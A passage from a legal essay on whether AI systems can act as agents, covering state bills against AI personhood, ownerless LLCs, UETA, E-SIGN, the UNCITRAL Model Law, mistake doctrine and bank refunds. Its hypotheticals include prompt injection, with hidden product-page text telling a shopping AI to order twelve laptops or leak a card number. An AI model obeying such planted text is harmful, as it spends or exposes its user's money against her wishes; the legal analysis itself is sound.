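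The North Dakota and Tennessee definitions govern how judges read their states' codes. They would not strictly apply when a judge decides whether someone is an agent at common law, although they would surely influence the decision. The Idaho and Utah laws do apply to common law. None of the four laws changes whether software can bind its user. If Ruth moved to Boise or Nashville and her AI system bought the laptop there, she would owe the price for the same reasons as in Delaware.

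AI was a minor concern in the first two states. Nichols told her colleagues that people were using personhood to keep others from exploiting natural resources, and she later credited the farming industry with raising the issue. Her example about machines was a planned robot brothel in Texas, which she said was about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone involved had mentioned rights for the robots. By 2026, software had become the main subject. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* cites companies that had appointed AI chief executives and attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems as candidates for public office.

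### The bills in Ohio, Missouri and Oklahoma

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity. Any such appointment would be void. This bar is a more direct way to prevent AI chief executives than a definition of "person." An AI system also could not own property, and whatever it produced or managed would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation." That wording could leave ownership unclear, because three different companies may have done those three things and the bill does not rank them.

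The bar applies to positions inside an entity. Ruth could still use an AI system to shop, and a company could probably use one to place its orders, though a system that ran the whole purchasing department might be close to being a manager.

According to News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, Representative Thad Claggett, who sponsors the Ohio proposal, wants to end the defense that "it wasn't me, the AI did it." Representative Cody Maynard gives a similar reason for Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, a shorter measure against personhood for AI and inanimate objects. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), he says the bill would stop people from using AI to "claim legal standing or avoid accountability."

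Denying personhood does little of this by itself. A company that blames its software usually argues that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the error. It is not asking the court to enter judgment against the software, so it can make the same argument in Idaho as in a state with no such law. The provisions on liability matter much more. The Ohio bill makes the owner or user who directed or employed an AI system responsible for harm it causes, whether or not the system was in proper use. It also lists grounds for making a parent company pay, including deliberately underfunding an AI subsidiary to escape damages.

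The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* copies much of this, including the bar on officers, directors and managers. It would void any attempt to shift blame "solely" onto an AI system. Yet the committee's version would also shield developers and deployers who follow a recognized set of risk standards from punitive damages and criminal liability, even after gross negligence.

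None of the three bills has become law. Missouri's passed a House committee 9 to 0 in March 2026 but died when the legislature adjourned, according to ungovr, a legislative tracker. Ungovr attributes the failure of the state's broader AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration and fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money. Oklahoma's passed the House 94 to 2 and stalled in the Senate. Maynard told Oklahoma Watch that he would look at ways to bring some of these ideas back (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, HPPR, 2026). Ohio's was still in its first committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469*, and will lapse if it does not pass before the two-year session ends on December 31.

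In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who runs an organization called The Harder Problem, objects to all of these laws because none has an expiration date or requires anyone to revisit the question as the science changes. Rost suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reports that scientific understanding has materially changed. The ban on personhood would stay in force in the meantime, so companies could not use the review to shift liability.

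The objection is strongest against bills that declare facts. Ohio's bill would provide that no AI system can "be considered to possess consciousness," whatever anyone later discovers. The objection is weaker against a rule that only addresses personhood, because consciousness has never been the legal test. Corporations are legal persons without being conscious, and the law could bar a conscious machine from acting as Ruth's agent or let an unconscious one do so. Rost also treats North Dakota's definition as permanently closing the question, when it is only a default. A review clause would make the most practical difference in Utah, where the courts cannot revisit the question themselves.

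### A company with no members

None of the four enacted laws forbids a company to let software make its decisions. Shawn Bayern's scheme for a limited liability company without members, which Powell used as a fallback, takes advantage of this. Bayern first set it out in 2014, and it works as follows:

1. A human founder registers the company and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company internally. Under it, the company does whatever a particular program decides, and it continues to exist if it has no members.
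3. The founder transfers money to the company, along with the rights to the program and the computers it runs on.
4. The founder resigns.

If every step is valid, the company still owns its property and can make contracts, but no human owns or directs it. Bayern uses a limited liability company because LLC statutes leave much to the operating agreement. A corporation, by contrast, needs a board, and American corporate statutes generally require directors to be natural persons.

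The fourth step is the doubtful one. Under the uniform act on these companies, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule because the act does not list it among the rules that an agreement cannot change. Under Delaware's statute, a company with no members dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period that the agreement sets. A lawyer could therefore try setting a very long period, such as a thousand years.

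A court could refuse to accept this arrangement. The uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and it is odd to say that an agreement of nobody controls a company forever. The 90-day rule also looks like a way to deal with companies whose owners have died, and a judge might well decide that the legislature never meant it to permit ownerless ones. In Bayern's second version, two companies are each other's only member. Each has a member, so the 90-day rule never applies, but a judge who disliked the first version would probably dislike this one too.

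A program running a company would also face practical obstacles. Every state requires a company to keep a registered agent, a human or another company that accepts legal papers for it. Federal rules require banks to identify an individual with significant responsibility for managing a company before opening an account for it, and "individual" there means a human being. The program could hire a person for either job, but that person could quit or talk to the police.

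Suppose the scheme works anyway, and such a company manages Ruth's savings. The company can owe her an agent's loyalty, but if it loses her money, she can recover only what it owns. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, whose essay is the subject of Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), note that a shell company with a perfectly traceable owner may also be unable to pay claims. They consider a minimum capital requirement for AI systems that nobody can trace to an accountable person or institution.

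Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepted Bayern's legal argument but warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies controlled by programs would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish helps most. A company's legal identity would also let the program do business without revealing that it was a program. LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop this, because companies can move their registration to another state or country, governments compete for the fees, and American states do not know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix the last problem by requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

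In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government in Argentina proposed a "non-human corporation," run by AI systems or robots, with human shareholders optional. The proposal is meant to attract AI businesses from abroad, and is an example of the competition between governments that LoPucki warned about. Yet The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative to sign anything that requires a person's signature. A human promoter would also have unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed, and companies subject to money-laundering rules would need a human compliance officer.

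Milei argues that a defined legal category would make these businesses easier to regulate. Experts who spoke to the news agency EFE disagreed, and its report included the phrase "laboratory of artificial impunity," which appears in the headline of ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). The proposal was still a bill in late September. Existing Argentine law does not provide for a company without persons, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*.

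The human roles in the Argentine bill fit Shruti Rajagopalan's history, in which idols, endowments and corporations have always acted through human officeholders. In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding anyone responsible. Personhood would give a lawsuit a named defendant, but no representative to answer it, no assets and no way to make the system stop. Rajagopalan sorts AI systems by whether one firm builds and runs the system, two known firms share the work, or nobody can identify the builder or the operator. In the third situation, agency law, negligence, strict liability and two other doctrines all fail at some point because they need an identifiable responsible party.

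Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. Operators would have to register and identify their systems, show that they could pay for harm, and keep records that let an authority trace a system throughout its life and suspend it. This would answer LoPucki's complaint that governments do not know who is in control, at least for operators who comply, but it would not make software anyone's agent.

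## How software can conclude a contract

A contract requires a bargain between two persons, and for more than 25 years American statutes have let either of them use a program to make it. The program does not have to be a person, so laws that exclude AI from personhood do not affect Ruth's laptop order. Contract law allows software to do a representative's work more clearly than any other part of the law does.

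The main statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a uniform act for the states. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, approved it in July 1999, and nearly every state has since enacted it, including Delaware. Many laws at the time were written for paper records. A Federal Reserve study had found more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their canceled checks. UETA's modest aim was to remove such barriers, and its drafters insisted that it is "NOT a general contracting statute." Ordinary contract law still determines whether Ruth and the shop have a deal, and on what terms.

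### Electronic agents and automated transactions

Section 2 of UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records," without review or action by an individual. In an automated transaction, no individual ordinarily reviews what happens on at least one side.

In the drafters' first example, a customer orders a book from Bookseller.com. The transaction is automated because a machine takes and confirms the order, even though the customer is human. In the second, a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges shipment, so both sides are automated. If an employee of the supplier checks each order, only the carmaker's side is automated, but the definition still covers the whole transaction.

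Ruth's purchase would therefore usually count as automated even if she approved it herself, because the shop processes orders without human review. Her AI system might not be an electronic agent for that order, since she reviewed it. This wouldn't matter much, because her own click would form the contract.

Section 14 sets out how these contracts come about:

1. The parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.
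2. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. It is enough that the individual does something they are free to refuse, and knows or has reason to know that it will cause the program to complete the deal. Clicking "I agree" is the usual example.
3. The law that would otherwise apply to the contract determines its terms.

Under the first rule, a person can enter a contract through software even while asleep. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine." Suppose Ruth tells her system on Monday to buy a certain laptop if the price falls below $900, and it places the order at 3 a.m. on Thursday. Her instruction on Monday supplies the intention. But section 14 says only that a contract "may" be formed, so the programs still have to exchange messages that amount to an offer and an acceptance. An inquiry about the price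 does not count as either.

UETA can also treat Ruth as having received a message she never saw. Under section 15, an electronic record is received when it enters a system that the recipient uses for that type of message and can retrieve it from, in a form the system can process, even if no individual knows about it. If Ruth's AI system manages the email account she gives to shops and files away a notice about the laptop without telling her, she has still received the notice. Other law determines the notice's legal effect.

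### Attribution under section 9

Section 14 covers how a contract can arise, but not whose contract it is. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person." This rule is nearly circular, and the drafters concede that it may seem obvious. The comment clarifies that a person's acts include those done through human agents and through an electronic agent, which the drafters again describe as a tool.

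In one of their examples, a business programs its computer to order goods when its inventory data meet certain conditions, and the computer sends a purchase order with the owner's name on it. Both the order and the signature are the owner's, just as if an authorized employee had typed the name. The signature can matter for Ruth too, because under the Uniform Commercial Code, the states' main statute on sales, a seller generally cannot enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more without a writing signed by the buyer. Her AI system can produce the electronic equivalent of that signed writing.

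The shop may prove that an order was Ruth's in any manner, including by showing that someone used her password or a code sent to her phone. That evidence would help the shop if she blamed a hacker, but under UETA it is not conclusive and does not even create a presumption. If her nephew borrowed her phone and told her system to order him a games console, the order would be in Ruth's name, but he would be the one using the tool. The shop would need another reason, such as apparent authority, to hold Ruth to the order.

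The comment is less clear about which person a machine's record should be ascribed to. It explains that section 9 prevents a record from being ascribed to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine." In 1999 one business often did both, but today Ruth operates a system that the provider trained and programmed. The act's introductory note points to Ruth, since it states that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine." This result is also sensible, because Ruth is the one who wants a laptop and the shop has no reason to think it is selling one to the provider.

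### "Autonomously, and not just automatically"

The drafters called an electronic agent a tool. They wrote that the employer of a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own." They assumed that such a program could act only within the limits of its preset programming.

They also expected that assumption to fail, perhaps within the useful life of the act. Quoting Tom Allen and Robin Widdison's 1996 article *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, they described computers that might learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. Such programs would act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

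Ruth's AI system looks much like what they predicted. She asks for a laptop that can edit video and costs less than $1,300. The system chooses which reviews to read, which shops to try and whether a refurbished machine will do, and nobody wrote out those steps in advance. The system still fits section 2, which requires the program to act without an individual's review but does not require preset steps. The assumption about preset programming appears only in the comment, which guides judges but is not part of the statute's text.

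Someone trying to escape a bad purchase would have a weak argument that software that seems to make its own choices falls outside UETA's definition of an electronic agent. They could argue that the drafters held users responsible for tools because tools have no will, so such software may not be a tool, and interpreting the definition "accordingly" could mean excluding it. But the drafters also invited courts to recognize new capabilities in electronic agents, and UETA exists to make electronic contracts more certain. Excluding such software would make contracts less reliable as software improved, and a shop would have to find out how a customer's software worked before it could trust an order.

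A better objection concerns intention. Ruth programmed nothing, so a court has to infer her intention from how she used the system. That is easy when she asks for a laptop at a stated price, but harder if she writes "sort out my home office" and the system orders a desk, a chair and a two-year subscription for printer ink. The court would probably find that she intended purchases of the general kind she asked for, which covers the desk and the chair. The subscription is more doubtful, and the rules on mistakes and unexpected acts may matter more there than the definition of an electronic agent.

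UETA excludes software that nobody is using, because a "transaction" requires two or more persons and section 9 attributes records only to persons. If a program runs on rented servers and has no identifiable user, like the untraceable systems that Cowen and Pearson discuss, a shop that accepts its order has no known buyer to sue.

### E-SIGN, New York and Virginia

The federal E-SIGN Act, codified in the U.S. Code as the chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes most online purchases. Its rule on electronic agents, in section 7001(h), is narrower than UETA's because it does not provide that programs can form contracts. It only prevents a contract from being rejected because a program took part, and only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

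E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable, so a shop suing Ruth would have to rely on other law, which in Delaware is section 9 of UETA. Congress lets a state displace E-SIGN's general provisions, as far as state law is concerned, by enacting UETA in its 1999 form. A state can also adopt different procedures if they are consistent with E-SIGN and do not favor a particular technology.

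E-SIGN matters more in New York, which has not adopted UETA and has its own statute on electronic signatures and records. If Ruth lived there, a judge could not invalidate her contract just because a program had placed the order, but would have to rely mainly on New York's common law to decide whether the order was hers. The shop would have less statutory text to cite than in Delaware, but the result would probably be the same, because UETA's drafters wrote that section 9 does not change existing rules on attribution.

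Virginia also has the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which covers deals in software and digital information. Maryland is the only other state to have adopted it. Under the Act's section in the Code of Virginia, *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), two programs form a contract if their operations "indicate acceptance of an offer" in the circumstances. Unlike section 14 of UETA, this section lets a court grant relief for fraud or electronic mistake.

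Virginia's rule for a human dealing with a program could produce different results as software improves. A term that the human adds does not become part of the contract if the human had reason to know that the program could not react to it. In 2000, a customer downloading a photo editor might have typed "only if I can get a refund within a year" into the box for a street address, and would have gotten the photo editor but no right to a refund. If the seller now uses an AI system that reads and answers messages, the customer has no reason to think it cannot react, so this rule no longer excludes the refund term. Other rules would determine whether the seller had agreed to it.

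### The UN Convention and the 2024 Model Law

The main international texts come from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts treaties and model statutes on commercial law. Its 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts applies to parties with places of business in different countries. Under Article 12, which resembles E-SIGN's rule, a contract does not lose its validity solely because no human reviewed each action of an "automated message system," whether one or both parties used one. The Convention does not cover purchases for personal or household use, so it would not apply to Ruth's laptop even if she bought it from a foreign shop.

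By 2024 the Convention was in force in 18 countries, and more than 30 had put its main provisions into their own law, according to the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with its newer Model Law. The United States has not joined the Convention (UNCITRAL, 2026).

The newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, grew out of a 2018 proposal by the Czech government that UNCITRAL's secretariat follow legal developments in AI and smart contracts (programs that carry out a contract automatically). UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, without a vote, recommending that all countries consider it. Like UETA, the Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it.

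The Model Law applies to systems that form or perform contracts, including contracts with consumers, but leaves consumer protection law and AI regulation in place. It settles the question about autonomy that UETA's drafters left to the courts. It defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can act without "necessary" human review or intervention. The word "necessary" means that a system still qualifies when someone supervises it. The system may also be "non-deterministic," so the same input can produce different outputs. The guide explains that AI systems can pursue a set objective without being limited to set actions, which describes Ruth's system well. UNCITRAL avoided the word "autonomous" because it could imply that software has an independent will.

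Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, for example by accepting the rules of a trading platform. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose," and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. They can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known about each step.

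Earlier UNCITRAL texts were written for systems programmed or run by a party to the contract or someone acting for that party. The Model Law also allows for systems run by an outside company. If Ruth orders a laptop through a shopping system on a provider's servers, the order is hers because she chose to buy and gets the laptop, even though the provider controls much of how the system works. She keeps any claim she has against the provider under other law, perhaps for steering her toward shops that pay it a commission.

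Article 7 also leaves the law of agency in place. Suppose Ruth asks her nephew to buy the laptop, and he uses an AI system to do it. The Model Law attributes the order to the nephew, as the person who used the system. If he had authority, agency law then attributes the order to Ruth, with the nephew as the only agent and the software as a tool.

UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on what users know or intend when their systems act. One suggestion was to infer the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user started using it. The drafters dropped the idea because national laws and the facts of particular cases vary too much. The Model Law therefore has no rule on whether Ruth counts as knowing about a battery defect when her AI system has processed information about it but she hasn't seen it.

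Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that UNCITRAL's earlier texts don't adequately address AI's autonomy and that differing national solutions impede cross-border trade. The first criticism applies better to attribution than to validity. Article 12 of the Convention never required a program to be predictable, and according to the guide, the 2005 definition still describes the systems in use. But the earlier texts gave courts little help in choosing between a user and a company that runs the system for the user, a question the Model Law at least addresses.

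No country appears to have enacted the Model Law, and UNCITRAL's September 2026 status table has no column for it. In May 2026 the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which replaces the term "electronic agent" with "automated message system" and adds a rule like article 12, but does not include the Model Law's rule on attribution. The government has yet to proclaim the dates on which the act takes effect.

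More enactments may come through the Commonwealth, which adopted a model law on digital trade in September 2025. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes it as a way to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one on automated contracting. Countries don't have to enact this model law either, and Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's electronic commerce model laws since the first, from 1996. UNCITRAL's secretariat is also combining all of these texts into one, according to a May 2026 note (UNCITRAL, 2026), so some legislatures may have a reason to wait.

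### Duties, offices and wills

UETA, E-SIGN and the Model Law can make an AI system's purchase effective, but none imposes a fiduciary duty on the system or its provider. They also do not require the software to consent to act for Ruth, since the required intention is hers.

These laws do not make software eligible for any office, such as notary. A notary is a public officer who confirms, among other things, that people signing documents are who they claim to be. UETA lets notaries sign electronically, but in the drafters' example the notary is still in the room with the buyer and checks the buyer's identity. Other state law determines who can be a notary.

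UETA is also limited to business, commercial and governmental dealings. Section 3 excludes transactions governed by the law on making wills, amendments to wills, and trusts that a will creates. If Ruth told her AI system to write and sign her will, UETA would not make it valid. A health-care power of attorney normally falls outside the act as well, because a person usually signs one on their own and not as part of a transaction. The drafters saw no need to exclude ordinary powers of attorney, so Ruth may be able to sign one electronically, but this does not mean she can name a program as her agent.

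UETA also leaves out most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including the articles on checks, bank transfers and investment securities. It covers the sale of her laptop, but it may not cover the payment for it or some of the trades her system makes with her savings.

These laws do not require a shop to deal with software. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to do business electronically, and E-SIGN does not force private parties to accept electronic records. A shop with a website has plainly agreed to electronic orders, but its terms can still require that a human place them, as Amazon is trying to do. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the Model Law would not override a contract term requiring human involvement. If the shop took Ruth's money and sent the laptop anyway, it would have trouble arguing that there was no sale, even if she had broken its terms of use.

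## When software agrees to something its user did not want

Suppose Ruth tells her AI system to buy one laptop for under $1,200, and it buys twelve at $1,150 each, for a total of $13,800. UETA attributes the order to her even though she never reviewed it, so she probably has a contract and needs a defense to get out of it.

A human helper might have left her better off. If her nephew had ordered twelve laptops after she asked for one, he would have had no actual authority to do so, and the shop would have had to rely on apparent authority. The law treats software as a tool, which has no authority to exceed, so Ruth has to use the rules on errors, mistakes and fraud. Under those rules, a lot depends on why the system bought twelve. Here are four possibilities:

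- Ruth's instruction was vague. She wanted one laptop for twelve volunteers to share, but she wrote "get the volunteers a laptop, under $1,200," and the system ordered one for each of them.
- The system malfunctioned. The shop's checkout page was slow, so the system kept resubmitting the order, and twelve separate orders went through.
- Someone tricked the system. The product page contained an instruction to order twelve, in white letters on a white background, which the system could read and Ruth could not. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
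- The system made a choice nobody foresaw. The laptop cost $1,250 on its own but $1,150 each for a dozen, and the system bought a dozen to keep the price under $1,200.

### Errors under UETA

Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some electronic errors, mainly those a human makes when dealing with someone else's machine. Ruth can avoid an order if she herself types 12 instead of 1 on the shop's website and the site gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly tell the shop that she did not intend the order, take reasonable steps to return the laptops, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can protect itself with a confirmation screen that shows the quantity, but it cannot remove the right through its terms of sale.

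This protection does not cover errors by Ruth's own AI system. The section applies to an error "made by the individual," and the official comment by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws classes a program's error as a "system error," which other rules govern. The drafters wanted to protect individuals because a machine may ship the goods before a human can correct the mistake. The same risk exists when Ruth's system places the order at 3 a.m., but the wording would make it hard for a court to extend the protection to that order.

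The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the section more broadly, so that individuals may avoid purchases AI systems made for them if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The vague instruction is the best case for this reading, because Ruth made that error herself. But she made it when instructing her own system, and the section requires an error in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person." She could reply that the system is the provider's electronic agent because it runs on the provider's servers. This probably fails too, since she used the system to place her order, which makes it her tool.

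Another rule in Section 10 can cover errors by software. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an erroneous message that the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests using this rule for spending limits. Ruth and the shop could agree that the shop will check with her before accepting an order above a certain amount. If the shop skipped the check, she could reverse the purchase.

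The agreement has to be with the shop, so the limit Ruth gave her own system does not count. The type of limit also matters. A cap of $1,200 per laptop would not have caught any of these purchases. A cap of $1,200 per order would have caught three of them but not the malfunction, where each of the twelve orders was for only $1,150. Few shoppers have such an agreement, and without one, the ordinary law of mistake applies to Ruth's purchases under section 10.

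### Mistakes by one party

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is the usual American statement of that law. Under section 153, a person who made a contract by mistake can cancel it if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract, materially hurt them, and was not a risk they bore. They must also show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

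Courts developed these rules for people, who can notice when the other side has made a mistake. In *Hartog v. Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The buyer accepted, but the trade normally priced skins by the piece, and the two sides had negotiated on that basis. The court held that the buyer could not reasonably have thought the offer was genuine.

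Under this approach, Ruth's argument is strongest in the malfunction case. A clerk who saw twelve identical orders from one customer within a minute would suspect a fault, so the shop arguably had reason to know about it. Her argument is much weaker in the vague instruction case, because a charity might well want twelve laptops. A court would probably make Ruth bear the risk of her own wording.

The bulk discount case is harder still for Ruth, because the shop offered the discount to attract orders like this one. She would have to argue that enforcing the contract was unconscionable. But she could resell eleven of the twelve new laptops, perhaps at a loss of a few thousand dollars, and courts rarely find enforcement unconscionable over that sort of loss.

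The rules are also hard to apply here because they concern what people believed when they made the contract, and neither Ruth nor anyone at the shop knew that this contract was being made. The best-known case on this problem involved cryptocurrency.

### *Quoine v. B2C2*

B2C2, a trading company, used a program to buy and sell cryptocurrencies on an exchange that Quoine ran in Singapore. The program calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, who designed it, wanted it to keep running even if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

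On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own trading program, which did about 98% of the exchange's market making (standing ready to buy and sell so that others can trade). The program stopped placing new orders, and by April 19 few orders were left. As a result, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

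In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, which made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the sales were void or voidable because its customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, such a mistake makes a contract void if the other side knew about it. If the other side should have known but did not, a court can set the contract aside only if that side behaved unconscionably.

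Since a program knows nothing in the relevant sense, the majority had to decide whose knowledge counted. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so the judges considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. A programmer who learned of an error and let the program go on exploiting it could not defend himself by saying he had written it innocently.

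Quoine could win only if Boonen had set the price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and had meant to take advantage of that. Quoine could not meet this test, because the trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought it unlikely anyone would trade at it.

The majority also thought the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because theirs was about how the exchange would work. At common law, the mistake has to be about a term of the contract. Ruth would have a stronger case on this point, because the number of laptops is a term.

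Jonathan Mance, who dissented, agreed that the common-law rule did not fit but would have set the trades aside under the court's more flexible powers. He asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought it was anything but a gross error. B2C2 had in effect said no the morning after the trades, in an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown." Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords," and that people who use them do not agree to accept whatever they do.

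If the same judges heard Ruth's case, they would probably disagree about the malfunction. The shop would win under the majority's test, because whoever wrote its checkout program had no reason to think that repeated orders could only be errors. Ruth would have a good chance of winning under Mance's test. She would probably lose on the bulk order under both tests, because it would not look like an error to anyone.

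The majority's approach is also hard to apply to AI systems. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own, and the appeal judges stressed that B2C2's program did only what its programmer had told it to do. If the shop sells through an AI system, the engineers who trained that system probably never thought about laptop orders. A court that asked what they knew would almost always find nothing, so the defense would almost never succeed. The majority also mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm," which here would be the shop, and it seems better to examine what the shop knew.

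### Hidden instructions

If the shop planted the hidden text, Ruth should win almost anywhere. The shop caused the mistake, which is one of the grounds in section 153. The *Quoine* majority would also allow relief against someone who designed a program to exploit other people's errors. Fraud is slightly harder to argue, because it usually requires a false statement, and "order twelve" is a command. If the hidden text instead said "sold only in packs of twelve", it would be a false statement if the shop also sold single machines.

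Suppose instead that a stranger hid the text in a customer review and the shop knew nothing about it. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a similar case in which B lies to A, and A therefore accepts a bad offer from C, who had no part in the lie. The majority could not see how the lie would undo A's contract with C. American law is a little more generous to the person deceived, who can generally cancel unless the other side, in good faith and without reason to know of the fraud, gave value or materially relied on the deal. A shop that had already shipped the laptops could probably keep the sale, but one that discovered the text before shipping might have to let Ruth cancel. Ruth could also sue the stranger, if she could find them.

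### The Model Law and Uganda's statute

Article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting was written for these situations, though countries can leave it out when they adopt the rest. It would prevent the shop from relying on the order if Ruth could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the article covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, as well as systems that work as designed but produce surprising results. It does not cover a human's typing errors.

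Ruth could probably show that the bulk purchase was unexpected, but not that the shop should have known this. The malfunction might satisfy both conditions. As people learn how AI systems fail, it could become harder to show that an action was unexpected. Under the guide, information that a user received about the system may be relevant, though the user may not have understood it. If a provider warned every customer that its system sometimes orders too much, a court might decide that Ruth should have expected twelve laptops. The same publicity would make it easier to show that the shop should have been suspicious.

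The article is optional because the drafters thought existing law could deal with unexpected results. They worried that a special rule might interfere with national doctrines and would create different law for contracts made by computers. Some thought a rule could still help countries whose law had gaps. The parties can agree not to apply the article, so a shop could try to exclude it in its terms of sale, although consumer law might not allow that.

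Other statutes protect the human who deals with a program. Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act, 2011*, as enacted, binds a person who uses an electronic agent to make a contract, whether or not they reviewed what it did. But someone who deals with an electronic agent is bound only if a person representing them could have reviewed the terms beforehand. This rule would not help Ruth much on an ordinary shop's website, where she could have read the terms. It could matter if her system and the shop's settled the terms in a fraction of a second.

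Uganda's rule on errors resembles UETA's but is oddly worded. It applies when the other party's electronic agent, not the human, makes a material error. Read literally, no contract forms unless that party tells the human about the error, has given them a chance to correct it, takes reasonable steps to return what it received, and has not benefited from it. UETA places similar conditions on a human who wants to cancel, so Uganda's drafters may have adapted a rule of that kind and moved the conditions to the other party. As written, the rule would protect Ruth if she asked the shop's assistant for one laptop and it recorded twelve.

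Unlike the Model Law, the Ugandan act also has a defense for malfunctions. A message from an automatic system is attributed to the person who had it programmed "unless it is proved that the information system did not execute the programming properly." This works well for a conventional program that sends an order twelve times because of a bug in the computer it runs on, but badly for an AI system that buys eleven unwanted laptops to get a bulk discount, since the computer may have executed every line of code correctly.

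### Getting the money back from the bank

Ruth's debit card has probably been charged by the time she notices the order, so she may ask her bank for a refund before she argues with the shop. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits her liability for "unauthorized" transfers. According to BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

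The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a natural person or an organization, and Ruth's AI system is neither. If it is her tool, she initiated the payment herself, so it was not unauthorized. She could argue that the provider, which is an organization, initiated it. But she gave the provider her card number, and the bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes a consumer fully liable when someone she allowed to make transfers exceeds that authority. She remains liable until she notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized. The comment's examples are a family member and a co-worker, so the bank could also refuse a refund if her nephew had bought the twelve laptops.

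She has much better protection from thieves. If hidden text made her system send her card number to a criminal, who then emptied her account, the transfers would probably be unauthorized. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorized when a third party made it with login details obtained by fraudulent inducement. A bank might object that the criminal deceived a program, not the consumer, but that seems weak because stealing from someone is still theft when the thief gets in by fooling an electronic lock.

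Hidden text that makes the system buy laptops is different, because nobody else gets into Ruth's account. Her own system sends the payment, so her position is much like that of someone persuaded by a con artist to send money. Under the CFPB's comment, a withdrawal at a cash machine is unauthorized if someone forced the consumer to make it, but the comment has no matching rule for a consumer who was fooled into making one. Ruth may also have received the laptops, which the bank could call a benefit.

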